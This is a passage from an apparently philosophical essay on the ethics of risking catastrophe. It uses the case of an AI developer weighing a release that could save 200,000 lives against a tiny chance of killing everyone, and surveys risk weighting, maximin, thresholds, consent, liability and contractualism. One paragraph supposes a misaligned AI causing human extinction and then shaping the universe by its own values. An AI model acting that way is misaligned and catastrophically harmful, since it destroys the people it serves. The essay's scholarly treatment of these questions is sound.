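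He concludes that cautious people's attitudes should get extra weight, but he rejects Buchak's default as too strong. He thinks it would be strange for an acquaintance to find fault with someone who took a risk on their behalf if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that the acquaintance would refuse it. And a government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable citizens think the dangers outweigh the benefits. He would also drop the extra weight where nobody can be harmed, as when one traveller picks a holiday that might be merely good instead of wonderful.

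### An argument for extinction, and the replies

Pettigrew then follows the principle to a conclusion few people would welcome. He imagines a donor choosing between a charity that tries to prevent human extinction and one that works towards a painless end for humanity. He measures value in years of extremely happy human life.

| Future | Probability without a donation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 1 in 100,000 | 10¹⁹ |
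| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | About 99 percent | 10¹¹ |
| Extinction within a century | 1 in 100 | 10⁴ |
| Long and miserable | 1 in 10 million | −10¹⁹ |

Preventing extinction clearly has the higher expected value, since the happy future is a hundred times more likely than the miserable one and as good as the miserable one is bad. With k = 1.5, the happy future's weight shrinks to about 3 in 100 million and the miserable future's grows to 15 in 100 million, so the donor should pay for extinction. Most people are somewhat averse to risk, and Pettigrew expects future people to be too. He therefore argues that even a donor who enjoys risk may have to pay for extinction on their behalf.

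He does not recommend acting on this. He expects many readers to take the result as a refutation of its assumptions about value, and he writes of his own overall conclusion, "I confess, I don't know."

In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) objects that the model treats extinction as safe. Animals would go on living and suffering after humans were gone. If a misaligned AI caused the extinction, it might then shape this region of the universe, and its values would be harder to predict than ours.

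His other objection is that, under risk-weighted utility, a choice can depend on how good or bad things are in places the choice doesn't affect. Mogensen supposes a 60 percent chance that there is no life beyond Earth, a 20 percent chance that there is a vast amount of happiness there and a 20 percent chance that there is an equally vast amount of misery. Once the donor includes this uncertainty, every option looks risky and human survival adds relatively little extra risk, so survival comes out ahead for whole-number values of k as high as 21.

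If this reply works against Pettigrew, it also weakens the case for caution about AI. In the standard case at k = 3, release has a deficit of 40,000 lives, but adding Mogensen's distant populations turns this into a surplus of about 58,000. It is hard to believe that a company's permission to endanger everyone on Earth could depend on whether happy aliens exist. This dependence seems to count more against risk-weighted utility than in favour of either verdict.

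Applying the weighting to total welfare, rather than to each person's prospects, can also require a gamble that everyone affected opposes. Suppose Asa and Bea can either have 2 units of welfare each for certain, or face a coin toss that gives one of them 5 and the other nothing. Both are cautious and prefer the certain 2. But the coin toss always produces a total of 5 rather than 4, so anyone who applies risk weighting to the total must choose it, even though both object. Nebel, in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that Buchak's approach likewise leads to choices that rational people would unanimously oppose. Mogensen thinks such cases undermine the principle, because its appeal was that nobody could reasonably reject a risk taken in accordance with it.

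Pettigrew, who sets out Asa and Bea's case in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), replies that the decision-maker mainly has to justify to people the attitude to risk behind the choice, rather than the choice itself. Asa and Bea were each considering their own welfare, while the decision-maker was considering total welfare, so they faced different problems. This reply is consistent, but it would be little comfort to Asa that the decision-maker had applied her caution to a total she never cared about.

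Applying the weighting to each person separately and then adding up the results would respect Asa and Bea's wishes. Mogensen points out that this doesn't work for people who will exist only if the decision goes one way, because they have no level of welfare to include in the other outcome. In the standard case, with only present people counted, the two methods agree because the same event is the worst outcome for everybody. Each of the 200,000 patients gains almost a whole life, each of the 8 billion loses k/100,000 of one, and the total is again 200,000 − k × 80,000.

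A patient would choose release at any k, and a healthy person thinking only of their own survival would choose waiting at any k. They disagree about who gains and who bears the danger, and their attitudes to risk play no part. The totals don't show this, though Buchak's principle was meant to bring it out. Buchak (2026) has since argued in a conference talk that taking risks for other people is closely tied to distributing benefits and burdens among them, and the standard case supports her on that point.

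### Maximin and the precautionary principle

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In the standard case, the worst outcome of release is 8 billion deaths and the worst outcome of waiting is 200,000, so maximin requires the developer to wait. Because the rule ignores probabilities, the developer would have to wait even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a trillion, and even if waiting were certain to kill 7 billion people. Buchak excludes maximin from the reasonable attitudes because it gives no weight to anything except the worst outcome.

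Most defenders of maximin restrict it to special circumstances. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, sets out three that the political philosopher John Rawls described:

- Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, or at least not with any confidence.
- The person choosing cares very little about gaining more than the amount that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have possible outcomes that the person could hardly accept.

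The philosopher Stephen Gardiner uses these conditions to defend a precautionary principle. Suppose option A will either win you $100 or get you shot, option B will either win you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist, and you have no idea of the odds. B is the better choice, since an extra $50 is not worth the possibility of being shot. If you knew that A would almost certainly win you $100 and B would almost certainly get you the slap, A might well be better.

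The standard case meets only Rawls's third condition. It fails the first because the probabilities are known, and the second because a gain of 200,000 lives is not trivial. For a real AI system, the first condition is much more plausible, because nobody has a well-founded probability. But the second would still fail for any system that promised important medical advances. Buchak raises this as a dilemma for people who want to apply maximin to climate policy. If the rule applies only where all outcomes short of disaster are about equally good, it will rarely apply. If it applies more widely, it makes us ignore costs and benefits that plainly matter.

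The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts two well-known official versions of the precautionary principle, which differ in strength. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread statement of 1998 goes further and calls for precautions whenever an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment. A maximiser of expected value can accept the Rio wording, since expected value calculations already include uncertain harms.

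Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, proposes a version of the precautionary principle limited to catastrophes, which calls for precautions against the worst case whenever a catastrophic outcome is possible. He gives three grounds: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians delay when the costs of precautions come now and the benefits much later, and some dangers have no known probability. Only the third ground supports a rule other than maximizing expected value. The first two are reasons to calculate expected value properly and act on the answer, so they would not give the developer in the standard case any reason to wait.

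Sunstein's later article stresses the limits of that rule. Eliminating the worst case may impose high risks and costs, prevent large benefits or even possible "miracles", or create new dangers of unknown size. For example, waiting a year could let a less careful rival release first or delay a defence against an engineered pandemic.

This objection is especially damaging to maximin. Suppose waiting also carries a chance of killing everyone, but only one in a billion. Release is then 10,000 times as dangerous as waiting, yet the worst outcome is the same for both, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either. Almost any action could conceivably lead to catastrophe, so anyone using maximin needs a way to exclude far-fetched possibilities. Gardiner therefore counts only realistic threats. Buchak likewise observes that anyone using maximin in general must first decide which possibilities are probable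 enough to consider.

### Thresholds for negligible risk

A negligible-risk threshold is a probability below which a decision-maker may ignore a possible harm. Without one, an absolute ban on risking lives would forbid even crossing the street to buy milk. Regulators have often set the threshold at one in a million.

A threshold also protects expected-value reasoning from Pascal's mugging. In this scenario, a stranger demands $5 and threatens, if refused, to kill an astronomical number of people by magic. However small a probability you give the threat, the stranger can name enough victims that paying has the higher expected value. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it lets a big enough prize or penalty, at any probability above zero, outweigh everything else. Risk weighting makes the problem with threats worse because it gives the disaster more weight.

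In the standard case, a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would remove the catastrophe from the decision. Release would then come out ahead by 200,000 lives, as if it were perfectly safe. A threshold of 1 in a million would leave the calculation unchanged. The choice of threshold matters more once future people are counted. With Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives included, an expected-value rule would forbid the release, but a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would permit it.

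Thresholds fail when someone divides a risk into small enough parts. A developer subject to a limit of one in a million could replace a single release with 20 partial ones, each carrying a 1 in 2 million chance of catastrophe. Each would meet the limit, but together they would carry the same risk as the single release, about 1 in 100,000. Even for a single release, analysts could divide the catastrophe by cause into 20 scenarios, such as an engineered virus or a nuclear war started by mistake, and find each one negligible. In Smith's example of a polluted river, the risk is divided among people, so each person downstream faces a tiny risk even though there will more likely than not be a victim.

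The obvious fix is to apply the threshold to the total probability of catastrophe, by any route, from everything the developer does. This stops developers from dividing a risk into parts that each fall below the threshold, but the result then depends on how much activity is counted together. A lifetime of driving can exceed a limit that every journey meets, and a whole country's driving exceeds any useful limit. Smith avoids this problem by judging risk by whether harm would be abnormal, instead of how improbable it is.

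A sharp cut-off also produces odd comparisons. With a limit of one in a million, a slightly greater chance of killing one person would count, while a slightly smaller chance of killing everyone would not. Smoothing the cut-off doesn't remove the difficulty, as the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show with a story. You are dying, and you hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for a hundred years at 0.999 × 0.999, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and removes only a thousandth of your remaining chance, so each looks worth making. After 50,000 trades you die that night, because your ticket for an unimaginably long life had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

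If every trade was an improvement, and a series of improvements is itself an improvement, then the last ticket is better than the first, which is fanaticism. If some trade was not an improvement, then at that point you should refuse to give up a thousandth of your chance of winning for a prize ten times as large, or for any larger prize. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. The only alternative is to deny that a series of improvements is an improvement, which means rejecting the Transitivity axiom.

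A negligible-risk threshold is a form of timidity, and so is a limit on how good or bad anything can be. According to Mogensen, standard axioms require such a limit once a gamble can have infinitely many outcomes. He notes that with this limit, as with risk weighting, a choice can depend on how well things are going in the rest of the universe.

Some timidity seems easier to accept than paying the mugger. But the dilemma arises for threats with no evidence behind them, at probabilities such as one in 10²¹, so it doesn't justify ignoring risks anywhere near 1 in 100,000. People buy fire insurance and wear seatbelts against risks of roughly that size.

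### One decision or the whole series

The devil's trades do their damage through repetition, and accepted risks can do the same. If each decision carries an independent chance p of catastrophe, the probability of surviving n of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each release carries Aaronson's 2 percent risk, the chance of survival is 82 percent after 10 releases and 67 percent after 20, and it falls below one half at the 35th, as Häggström warned. As a rule of thumb, survival falls below one half after about 0.69/p decisions if each carries a risk p. A regulator would have to limit the risk of each release to about 1 in 3,500 to keep the total risk over 35 releases down to 1 percent.

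These figures assume that the risk of each release is independent of the others. If the 2 percent instead came from doubt about one fixed fact, such as whether a certain design is dangerous at all, surviving the first release would be good evidence of safety, and the total risk from 35 releases might be little more than 2 percent. New AI systems probably lie somewhere in between, since each resembles its predecessors but can also do things they could not.

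Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, explains why it matters whether we judge a choice alone or as part of a series. Machines such as self-driving cars make decisions on behalf of people, and Thoma calls the question of which people the moral proxy problem. A car might act for its owner, who will face a given emergency at most once, or for its designers and regulators, who decide how thousands of cars will behave.

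In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50 percent chance of saving three and otherwise saves nobody. The second option has the higher expected value, 1.5 lives, but Thoma thinks many people would choose the certain rescue and would be neither irrational nor immoral to do so. If someone must set a policy for a hundred independent choices like this, however, insisting on the certain rescue looks unreasonable. That policy would save exactly 100 people, while the risky one would save 150 on average, with less than a 0.5 percent chance of saving fewer than 100.

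Her other example involves a car approaching a stumbling pedestrian. Staying in lane carries a 0.3 percent chance of killing one person, and changing lanes carries a 0.1 percent chance of killing two. A driver might reasonably stay in lane to rule out causing two deaths. But across 100,000 such emergencies, staying in lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200. The chance that changing lanes would kill more than 250 is less than 1 percent.

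Risk-weighted utility reproduces this change. At k = 3, the single risky rescue scores 0.375 lives against 1 for the certain one, but over a hundred rescues the risky policy scores about 137 against 100. Wilkinson (2022) discusses more general long-run arguments, on which each decision belongs to a very long sequence, so theories that permit risk aversion imply nearly the same choices as expected value.

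Thoma doesn't claim that the designer's view is always right. Under the designer's view, an owner who would have made the certain rescue has to live with the result when the machine gambles and saves nobody, and a company or government gains control over choices that individuals used to make for themselves. But under the owner's view, more people will almost certainly die overall.

Like the long-run argument for expected value, Thoma's argument for ignoring risk aversion works only when losses are independent and survivable. A hundred releases like the one in the standard case would save 20 million people if all went well, and would carry about a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. Both the benefit and the danger are a hundred times greater than for a single release, so the tie still falls at about k = 2.5, and repetition does not weaken the case for caution.

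When the rule ignores risks below a threshold, assessing releases together leads to more caution than assessing them separately. Suppose a thousand developers each plan one release with an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, and the law treats any chance below 1 in 10,000 as negligible. Each developer's release falls below the limit, but a regulator looking at all of them sees about a 1 in 100 chance that everyone will die. The public faces this combined risk, because a catastrophe from any one release would kill everyone.

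## Rights against risk, and consent

Under all the rules so far, the developer compares what might happen if it releases with what might happen if it waits. Many people would object to making this comparison at all. They would say that nobody gave the company permission to endanger them, so the choice is not the company's to make. This objection depends on a right not to be put at risk by others. Philosophers have found the right hard to state, because a version strict enough to forbid the gamble with the revolver also tends to forbid everyday acts that carry a tiny risk to others, such as making toast.

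### The puzzle about small risks

In 1974, Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of killing someone violates their rights, if killing them does. He doubted that rights theorists could answer by setting a minimum probability. In the tradition he had in mind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. Because that tradition sets no minimum harm, it has no obvious place for a minimum probability. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that a moral theory may treat a slight chance of a grave harm differently from a slight harm. But he agrees that any minimum probability would have to come from outside the theory of rights.

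Judith Thomson examined two ways of stating the right, which Smith calls the Risk Thesis and the High Risk Thesis. Under the Risk Thesis, we have a right that others not expose us to any risk of harm, so even making toast could violate it if that put others at slight risk. Under the High Risk Thesis, the right covers only risks above some threshold. A variation on Russian roulette that both Nozick and Thomson discuss poses a difficulty for this second thesis. Suppose the man who shoots at the sleeper first picks his revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which contains a bullet. With six chambers in each, the sleeper's chance of dying is 1 in 600,000, which is below a threshold of, say, 1 in 500,000. Yet a bystander could rightly use force to stop him. The standard case is more dangerous than this game, since each person's chance of death is 1 in 100,000, the same as if the man had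 picked from about 16,700 revolvers.

The philosopher David McCarthy accepts the Risk Thesis but denies that making toast is therefore wrong. If you suddenly fall ill and the only drug that can save you belongs to someone else, you may take it without asking. This infringes the owner's rights, but permissibly. McCarthy thinks making toast likewise infringes the neighbours' rights, but the reasons for making it outweigh the infringement. Smith objects that rights are worth very little if a wish for toast can override them.

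McCarthy also has to explain why making toast is acceptable and the revolver game is not, since the game would be safer than making toast if it used enough revolvers. He answers that the man with the revolver intends to impose a risk. Smith replies with the case of a man whose toaster is broken, and who plays the game on a sleeping person because someone has promised him a slice of toast for it. This man has no wish to endanger anyone, but his act is hardly better. If Smith is right, a developer cannot defend a release just by saying that it never intended the danger.

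### Safe options, freedom and normal outcomes

John Oberdiek thinks that the wrong in imposing a risk on someone is that it takes away safe options and so reduces the person's autonomy. A walker surrounded by hidden traps likewise has fewer safe directions to go in, even if they never step in one or learn that the traps exist. In later work, Oberdiek counted the loss of autonomy as a harm in itself, according to Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* (2021).

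A reviewer for Jotwell (2013), an online journal about legal scholarship, objects that risk "limits" options only metaphorically. Steigleder's objection is more specific. Suppose a toxin harms only the quarter of people who have a certain hidden trait. The others lose no safe option, but exposing them is still wrong, because nobody can tell who has the trait. Roadworks, on the other hand, close off parts of a pavement but violate nobody's rights if the holes are visible and fenced. This suggests that traps are wrong because they are dangerous. A worldwide catastrophe is an even harder case for Oberdiek. After the release, people can do everything they could do before, and every option carries the same extra chance of death, so there is no trap to avoid.

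Steigleder argues from people's limited knowledge that everyone has a right that others not expose them to serious harm without sufficient reason. Someone picks up a pistol without knowing whether it is loaded, aims it at a companion and pulls the trigger. The magazine turns out to be empty, so there was never any objective danger. The act was still wrong, because a reasonable person would have had to assume beforehand that the pistol might be loaded. But Steigleder also recognises a limited right to do things that endanger others, since a total ban would restrict people too severely.

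To balance these rights, Steigleder divides risks into two kinds. A risk to freedom, or F-risk, is one that people may generally impose because a ban would restrict them unduly. A risk to well-being, or W-risk, is one that they generally may not impose. F-risks include risks of mild harm, such as passing on a cold, and of harm that the person responsible can make good. You may drink coffee over a borrowed book if you could replace it, but not over a first edition with a personal dedication. Driving is also an F-risk, despite the deaths it causes, as long as drivers can control the danger by taking care. He counts all other risks as W-risks, including any danger to a great many people at once, even if it looks controllable.

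Steigleder allows W-risks if the people exposed agree, if more important rights are at stake, or if the risk belongs to a social practice that protects everyone from greater risks. In the standard case, nobody has agreed to the release. The release would probably save many lives, and Steigleder thinks a very good chance of doing so might justify imposing a smaller risk of severe harm on others. However, he restricts this to emergencies and excludes practices that impose the risk permanently, so it could hardly cover a company that releases a new system every few months. The appeal to a social practice requires that each person exposed be better protected overall, which is not true of a healthy person who gains nothing from the new treatments.

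Smith keeps the High Risk Thesis but changes what "high risk" means. If the sleeper died in the game with 100,000 revolvers, the death would need no special explanation, because the bullet had to be in some chamber and this one was as normal a place for it as any other. If a neighbour died because someone made toast, we would look for a faulty wire, a gas leak or a reason why nobody raised the alarm. Smith calls an outcome abnormal to the extent that it needs special explanation. On his account, an act violates our rights if it could harm us without anything sufficiently abnormal happening. The revolver game therefore violates the sleeper's rights however many revolvers there are, but making toast does not violate the neighbour's.

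This account also prevents people from hiding a risk by spreading it thinly. If it would be normal for somebody downstream of the chemical to come to harm, there must be a particular person whose harm would be normal. The account has more trouble with harms that are abnormal but likely. Smith imagines a river guarded by fences and penalties, with so many people living nearby that someone will probably get in anyway and be poisoned. On this account, if the fences make each person's poisoning abnormal enough, dumping the chemical violates nobody's rights. Smith concedes that some readers will balk at this.

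Repetition creates a similar problem. A catastrophe that would be abnormal after each of a thousand releases is just as abnormal after all of them, even though each release adds to its probability. Smith mentions that one could also accept a probability limit. That would rule out the repeated releases, which raise each person's chance of death, but not the fenced river, where each person's chance stays at one in a million.

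To apply Smith's account to the standard case, we would need to know how the catastrophe would come about. If the developer cannot predict how its system will behave, and nothing in the design rules out an attempt to kill everyone, a disaster would resemble the bullet in the chamber. If several well-tested, independent safeguards would all have to fail first, it would be more like the kitchen fire. On Smith's account, imposing the same 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster could therefore violate everyone's rights in the first case and nobody's in the second.

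### A fair system of risk-taking

Hansson grants everyone a right against exposure to risk, then asks what conditions override it, which he calls the exemption problem. If total benefits only had to outweigh the risk, a factory could endanger its neighbours for the profit of people elsewhere. But if each act had to give every exposed person a benefit greater than their own risk, nearly all traffic would stop, since a stranger's driving does not benefit the people it endangers.

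Hansson therefore allows exchanges of risk. Drivers endanger one another, and each gains from being allowed to drive. People can also exchange different risks. You may live beside a factory whose product you never use, while someone who uses it lives beside a factory that makes something you buy. Such a system could still be grossly unfair if it protected an upper class completely while workers faced serious dangers and were only marginally better off than they would be outside society. His final rule is that a person may be exposed to a risk only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that benefits them.

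Whether the release passes this test depends on who the 200,000 are. If anyone could be among them, release improves each person's chance of survival. If they are patients with a known disease, everyone else would need to benefit from the wider system, such as through treatments for their own illnesses in other years. There is also little reciprocity in imposing the risk, because only a handful of companies could make a release that might kill everyone, whereas most adults can learn to drive. And because a catastrophe would end the wider system, people would have to receive their share of the benefits before it happened.

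### Absolute prohibitions

A stricter view holds that killing innocent people is wrong no matter how much good it would do. This view doesn't tell the developer what to do, because the release will probably kill nobody. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that every way of extending an absolute prohibition to uncertain cases has problems. The prohibition would forbid almost everything if it covered any chance of killing, and almost nothing if it covered only acts certain to kill. A probability threshold fails over a long series of acts, as thresholds for negligible risk do.

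Huemer's main example is criminal justice. Suppose it is absolutely wrong to punish an innocent person, and that a court may convict only if the chance of innocence is below some threshold. Over millions of trials, the courts will almost certainly punish some innocent people, even if they convict only when the chance of innocence in each case is a thousandth of the threshold. Each verdict would then be permissible, but the system as a whole would be forbidden. If jurors had to keep their own running total of risk below the threshold, a defendant's fate could depend on how often the jurors had served before.

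An absolutist might instead limit the risk to each individual, since no particular citizen faces a high chance of wrongful conviction. Huemer replies with the example of a soldier who can end a just war in either of two ways, both of which would save far more lives than they take. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or he can have a computer randomly choose and destroy one of ten cities, each with a million innocent inhabitants. Under a limit of 10 percent per person, he must destroy a city. This objection is especially serious for catastrophes, because a per-person limit does not depend on how many people would die.

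Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, replies that these arguments defeat only some kinds of absolutism. They work against the view that an act's own riskiness can make it forbidden regardless of the alternatives. An absolutist can compare the available acts instead, and he describes two rules for doing so:

- *Lexicographic moral value*: choose the act with the highest expected value in terms of avoiding wrongs, and consider other benefits only to break ties.
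- *Bounded moral value*: maximise expected moral value, but when benefits compete with avoiding a wrong, each further benefit counts for less, and their total never reaches the value of avoiding the wrong.

Both rules rest on the idea that doing good loses some or all of its moral value if we do wrong to achieve it. For example, a society's happiness would do little or nothing to justify torturing a child to secure it.

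In the standard case, the lexicographic rule requires waiting. But it would also require waiting if the chance of catastrophe were one in a trillion, and it seems to forbid making toast, since eating plain bread is safer. Lee-Stronach acknowledges that such a strict ranking needs a justification.

Whether the bounded rule permits release depends on whether wrongs are added together across people. If killing everyone counts as a single wrong, a 1 in 100,000 chance of it has little weight, and release may be permissible. If it counts as 8 billion wrongs, the expected number of wrongs is 80,000, which no benefit under the ceiling can match. But then no benefit could justify any project with an expected death toll of one or more, which would probably rule out most motorways.

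### Giving deaths caused more weight

Huemer recommends giving up infinite weights. If the certainty of doing some wrong counts against an act with a finite weight W, then a probability p of doing it counts with weight p × W. Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, is developing a decision theory for deontologists, who think that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best outcome. He lists among their typical beliefs that duties not to harm people are more demanding than duties to help them. A simple way to combine these ideas is to count each death the developer causes as λ times as bad as a death it fails to prevent. In the standard case,

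Score for release ≈ 200,000 − λ × 80,000

| λ | Score for release | Highest acceptable chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +120,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| 2 | +40,000 | 1 in 80,000 |
| 2.5 | About 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5 | −200,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 10 | −600,000 | 1 in 400,000 |

Releasing and waiting tie at λ = 2.5, the same value as for Buchak's k, because both numbers multiply the weight of the catastrophe. Any higher λ forbids release. The two have different justifications, so a developer could accept both and multiply them. If k and λ were each 1.6, their product would be 2.56 and the developer would have to wait, although neither value alone would require it.

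It is hard to say how large λ should be. Lazar mentions killing one innocent person so that their organs can save five others. Anyone who thinks this is wrong must give that killing more than five times the weight of a death they fail to prevent. But the surgeon uses the victim as a means, whereas the developer's victims would die as a side effect. Many people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, which suggests a λ of no more than 5 for side effects. The critical value of 2.5 is well within the range still in dispute.

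The extra weight should presumably apply only to people who have not accepted the risk. If λ is 5 for them and 1 for everyone else, release becomes permissible once more than 62.5 percent of the world's population has agreed, even if the other 3 billion people refuse. Some would say those refusals should be enough to stop the release, but no finite λ can represent such a veto.

### Asking everyone

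Häggström compares AI companies with a taxi driver who reaches a bridge just as it starts to open for a ship. The driver asks the three passengers, all from one family, whether to try jumping the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse. With a new AI model, nobody can reliably estimate the probability of catastrophe, the stakes are vastly greater, and the company has not asked. Häggström thinks all three differences make the company's duty of restraint stronger than the driver's. The example is persuasive about the need to ask, but less so about whether the gamble is worth taking, since a release might bring benefits much greater than five minutes saved.

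Asking works in a taxi because the driver can consult everyone and turn back if anyone objects. Medicine has a similar practice in informed consent. Häggström, drawing on an earlier article by Hansson, describes a dilemma about extending that practice to large engineering projects. If everyone affected has a veto, a single refusal stops a project, and technological progress halts. Hansson has described the result as "a society of stalemates", in which you could stop me driving through your town and I could stop you heating your house with coal. If people lack a veto, they cannot opt out, and Hansson would not call the arrangement informed consent.

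Granting vetoes only over risks of extinction would allow roads and power stations to go ahead, but in the standard case, one person's refusal would still leave 200,000 others to die. If waiting also carried some chance of extinction, someone could veto waiting too, and the developer would have no permissible option.

### Tacit, hypothetical and democratic consent

People can consent tacitly through their conduct, as a passenger does by boarding a ferry, but conduct counts as consent only if they had a reasonable alternative. Steigleder describes a worker who takes a job among dangerous chemicals because he has no other way to feed his family. His choice may be rational, but it does not entitle his employer to expose him to the chemicals if the employer could easily make the work safer. People who go on living on Earth after a company announces a release have even less choice. Using the company's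 products isn't consent to the risk either, because giving them up would not make the user any safer.

Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under specified conditions, and it depends heavily on those conditions. Harsanyi's choosers, each with an equal chance of being anyone, would accept the release. Rawls gave his choosers no probabilities and concluded that they would follow maximin, so they would wait. Hansson argues that if people agree only because they all apply the same decision rule, their agreement adds nothing to the rule. Contractualism, which requires a decision to be defensible to each actual person, does not depend on this kind of agreement. Hypothetical consent also gives no answer to someone who would in fact have refused.

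Häggström wants the public to decide collectively. He thinks this would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaigns and voters were well informed about it. In his view, neither condition was met as of August 2025. A favourable opinion poll would not be enough, because answering a poll does not authorise anything. An election does authorise a decision, but it also binds the minority, so each person has a say but cannot veto the outcome.

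It is also unclear who should vote. An American election would include at most about 4 percent of the people at risk, and no existing institution could hold a binding vote of everyone. Even a worldwide majority might not satisfy Steigleder, who accepts unequal risks only if society protects the basic rights of those who fare worst.

### Compensation when nobody is left

When people cannot refuse a risk, society can at least promise to compensate them. Steigleder wants society to insure everyone against the dangers of practices that benefit all, with larger contributions from those who benefit more. Liability law makes companies pay for the harm they cause, which also gives them a reason to prevent it. In the United States, a company can be liable even if it only did what its competitors did. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat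 operator breached its duty of care by not having a working radio receiver on board, although going without one was common practice.

Liability deters a company less when the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Kierans and colleagues compare AI with nuclear power, where an accident could cost more than any industry could pay. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for radiation damage at the maximum insurance available to the industry. The cap helps victims get some money quickly but does not limit the damage itself. Kierans and colleagues still see it as a possible model for AI, because it can encourage companies to adopt rigorous safety standards voluntarily. The European Union proposed a directive on AI liability but abandoned it in early 2025.

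In the standard case, a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing 8 billion people has an expected cost of about $1.1 trillion, using the US Transportation Department's figure of $14.2 million per death. But a company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss from the catastrophe is at most $10 million, less than a hundred-thousandth of the expected cost. The company would lose even that only if somebody survived to sue, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to avoid causing extinction.

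Paying each person $142 in advance would solve this problem, but that price leaves out the loss of everyone else they know, and someone who is paid but cannot refuse the risk has not agreed to it. To deter developers from risking extinction, the law has to act before any harm occurs, for example by requiring a licence for the release or by punishing the risk itself, as a court would punish the man with the revolver.

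## Justifying the risk to each person

Even if a developer cannot get permission from 8 billion people, it might still owe each of them a justification for the risk. Under contractualism, imposing the risk is wrong unless it can be justified to every person exposed.

### Scanlon's test

T. M. Scanlon's version of the test permits an act only if no one could reasonably reject a principle that allows it. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, explains how to apply this by comparing complaints. A person has a complaint against an option if another available option would leave them better off, and the complaint is stronger the more they stand to lose. The procedure is:

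1. List each person's complaint against each option.
2. Compare the complaints one by one to find the strongest complaint against each option.
3. Choose the option whose strongest complaint is weakest.

Under Scanlon's test, people may complain only about what an option does to them personally, and nobody may add different people's complaints together. In his best-known example, Jones, a worker in a television transmitter room, has had an accident and is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, which will annoy millions of viewers. If we added up the annoyance, enough viewers would outweigh Jones, even though no one experiences the combined annoyance the way Jones experiences his pain. On Scanlon's test, no number of viewers can outweigh him, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his.

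In this example everyone's fate is known. But someone exposed to a small risk of death may die or be unharmed, so it is unclear how strong their complaint is. Contractualists disagree about whether to measure it by the person's prospects before the outcome is known (ex ante) or by the outcomes people will or may end up with (ex post).

### Complaints based on prospects

On the ex ante version, a one-in-a-million chance of death gives a person a complaint roughly one-millionth as strong as certain death would. The philosopher Aaron James recommends this version in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012), where he warns that judging by outcomes would make it hard to justify the risks that most public policy creates.

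Vaccination is the best example for the ex ante version. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) takes a case from the philosopher Johann Frick in which a vaccine would protect 100 million children from a serious but non-fatal disease, but would give each child an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying. About 100 children would die, yet beforehand vaccination is in every child's interest. Frick argues that if there were only one child, we should clearly vaccinate. A second child in the same position doesn't compete with the first, so we should vaccinate both, and the same reasoning extends to all 100 million.

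Frick uses a "Decomposition Test" to prevent an abuse of this reasoning. The test requires every separate action to be justifiable to each person when someone takes it. A policy of picking a few people at random for harmful medical experiments might improve everyone's prospects before the draw. But after the draw, the experimenters would be imposing severe harm on particular people who gain nothing from it, so the policy fails the test.

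The ex ante version is least plausible when we must choose between saving a known victim and saving unknown ones. Francis imagines a lottery that will kill 800 out of 8 million New Yorkers. We can save either those 800 or Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly die. Each New Yorker has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, so Ted has by far the strongest complaint. The ex ante version therefore implies that we should save him, which Francis thinks is plainly wrong.

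Frick answers that complaints are only one part of morality, and that the good of saving many lives can outweigh them. Francis replies that this other part of morality would need its own rule to stop headaches from outweighing deaths. If such a rule also handled the lottery correctly, it is hard to see what the complaints would add.

### Complaints based on outcomes

Scanlon's own early argument points towards the ex post version. Suppose a self-interested person with an equal chance of being anybody would choose principle A. The people who do worst under A, whom Scanlon calls the Losers, end up extremely badly off, while another principle would leave nobody nearly as badly off. The Losers seem to have a reasonable objection to A, even though A looked like a good gamble beforehand.

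The philosopher Michael Otsuka's roulette wheel example illustrates the attraction of this view. A comet carrying a deadly pathogen is approaching the United States, and the government has two ways to stop it. One will cause a Florida man, Bob Johnson, to lose his leg. The other will place all 40 million Californians under a roulette wheel that will kill one of them at random. Each Californian's risk is 1 in 40 million, so on the ex ante version Bob's complaint is the strongest and the government should spin the wheel. On the ex post version, the government knows that somebody will die, and that person's complaint outweighs the loss of a leg. Otsuka thinks the government should choose the option in which Bob loses his leg.

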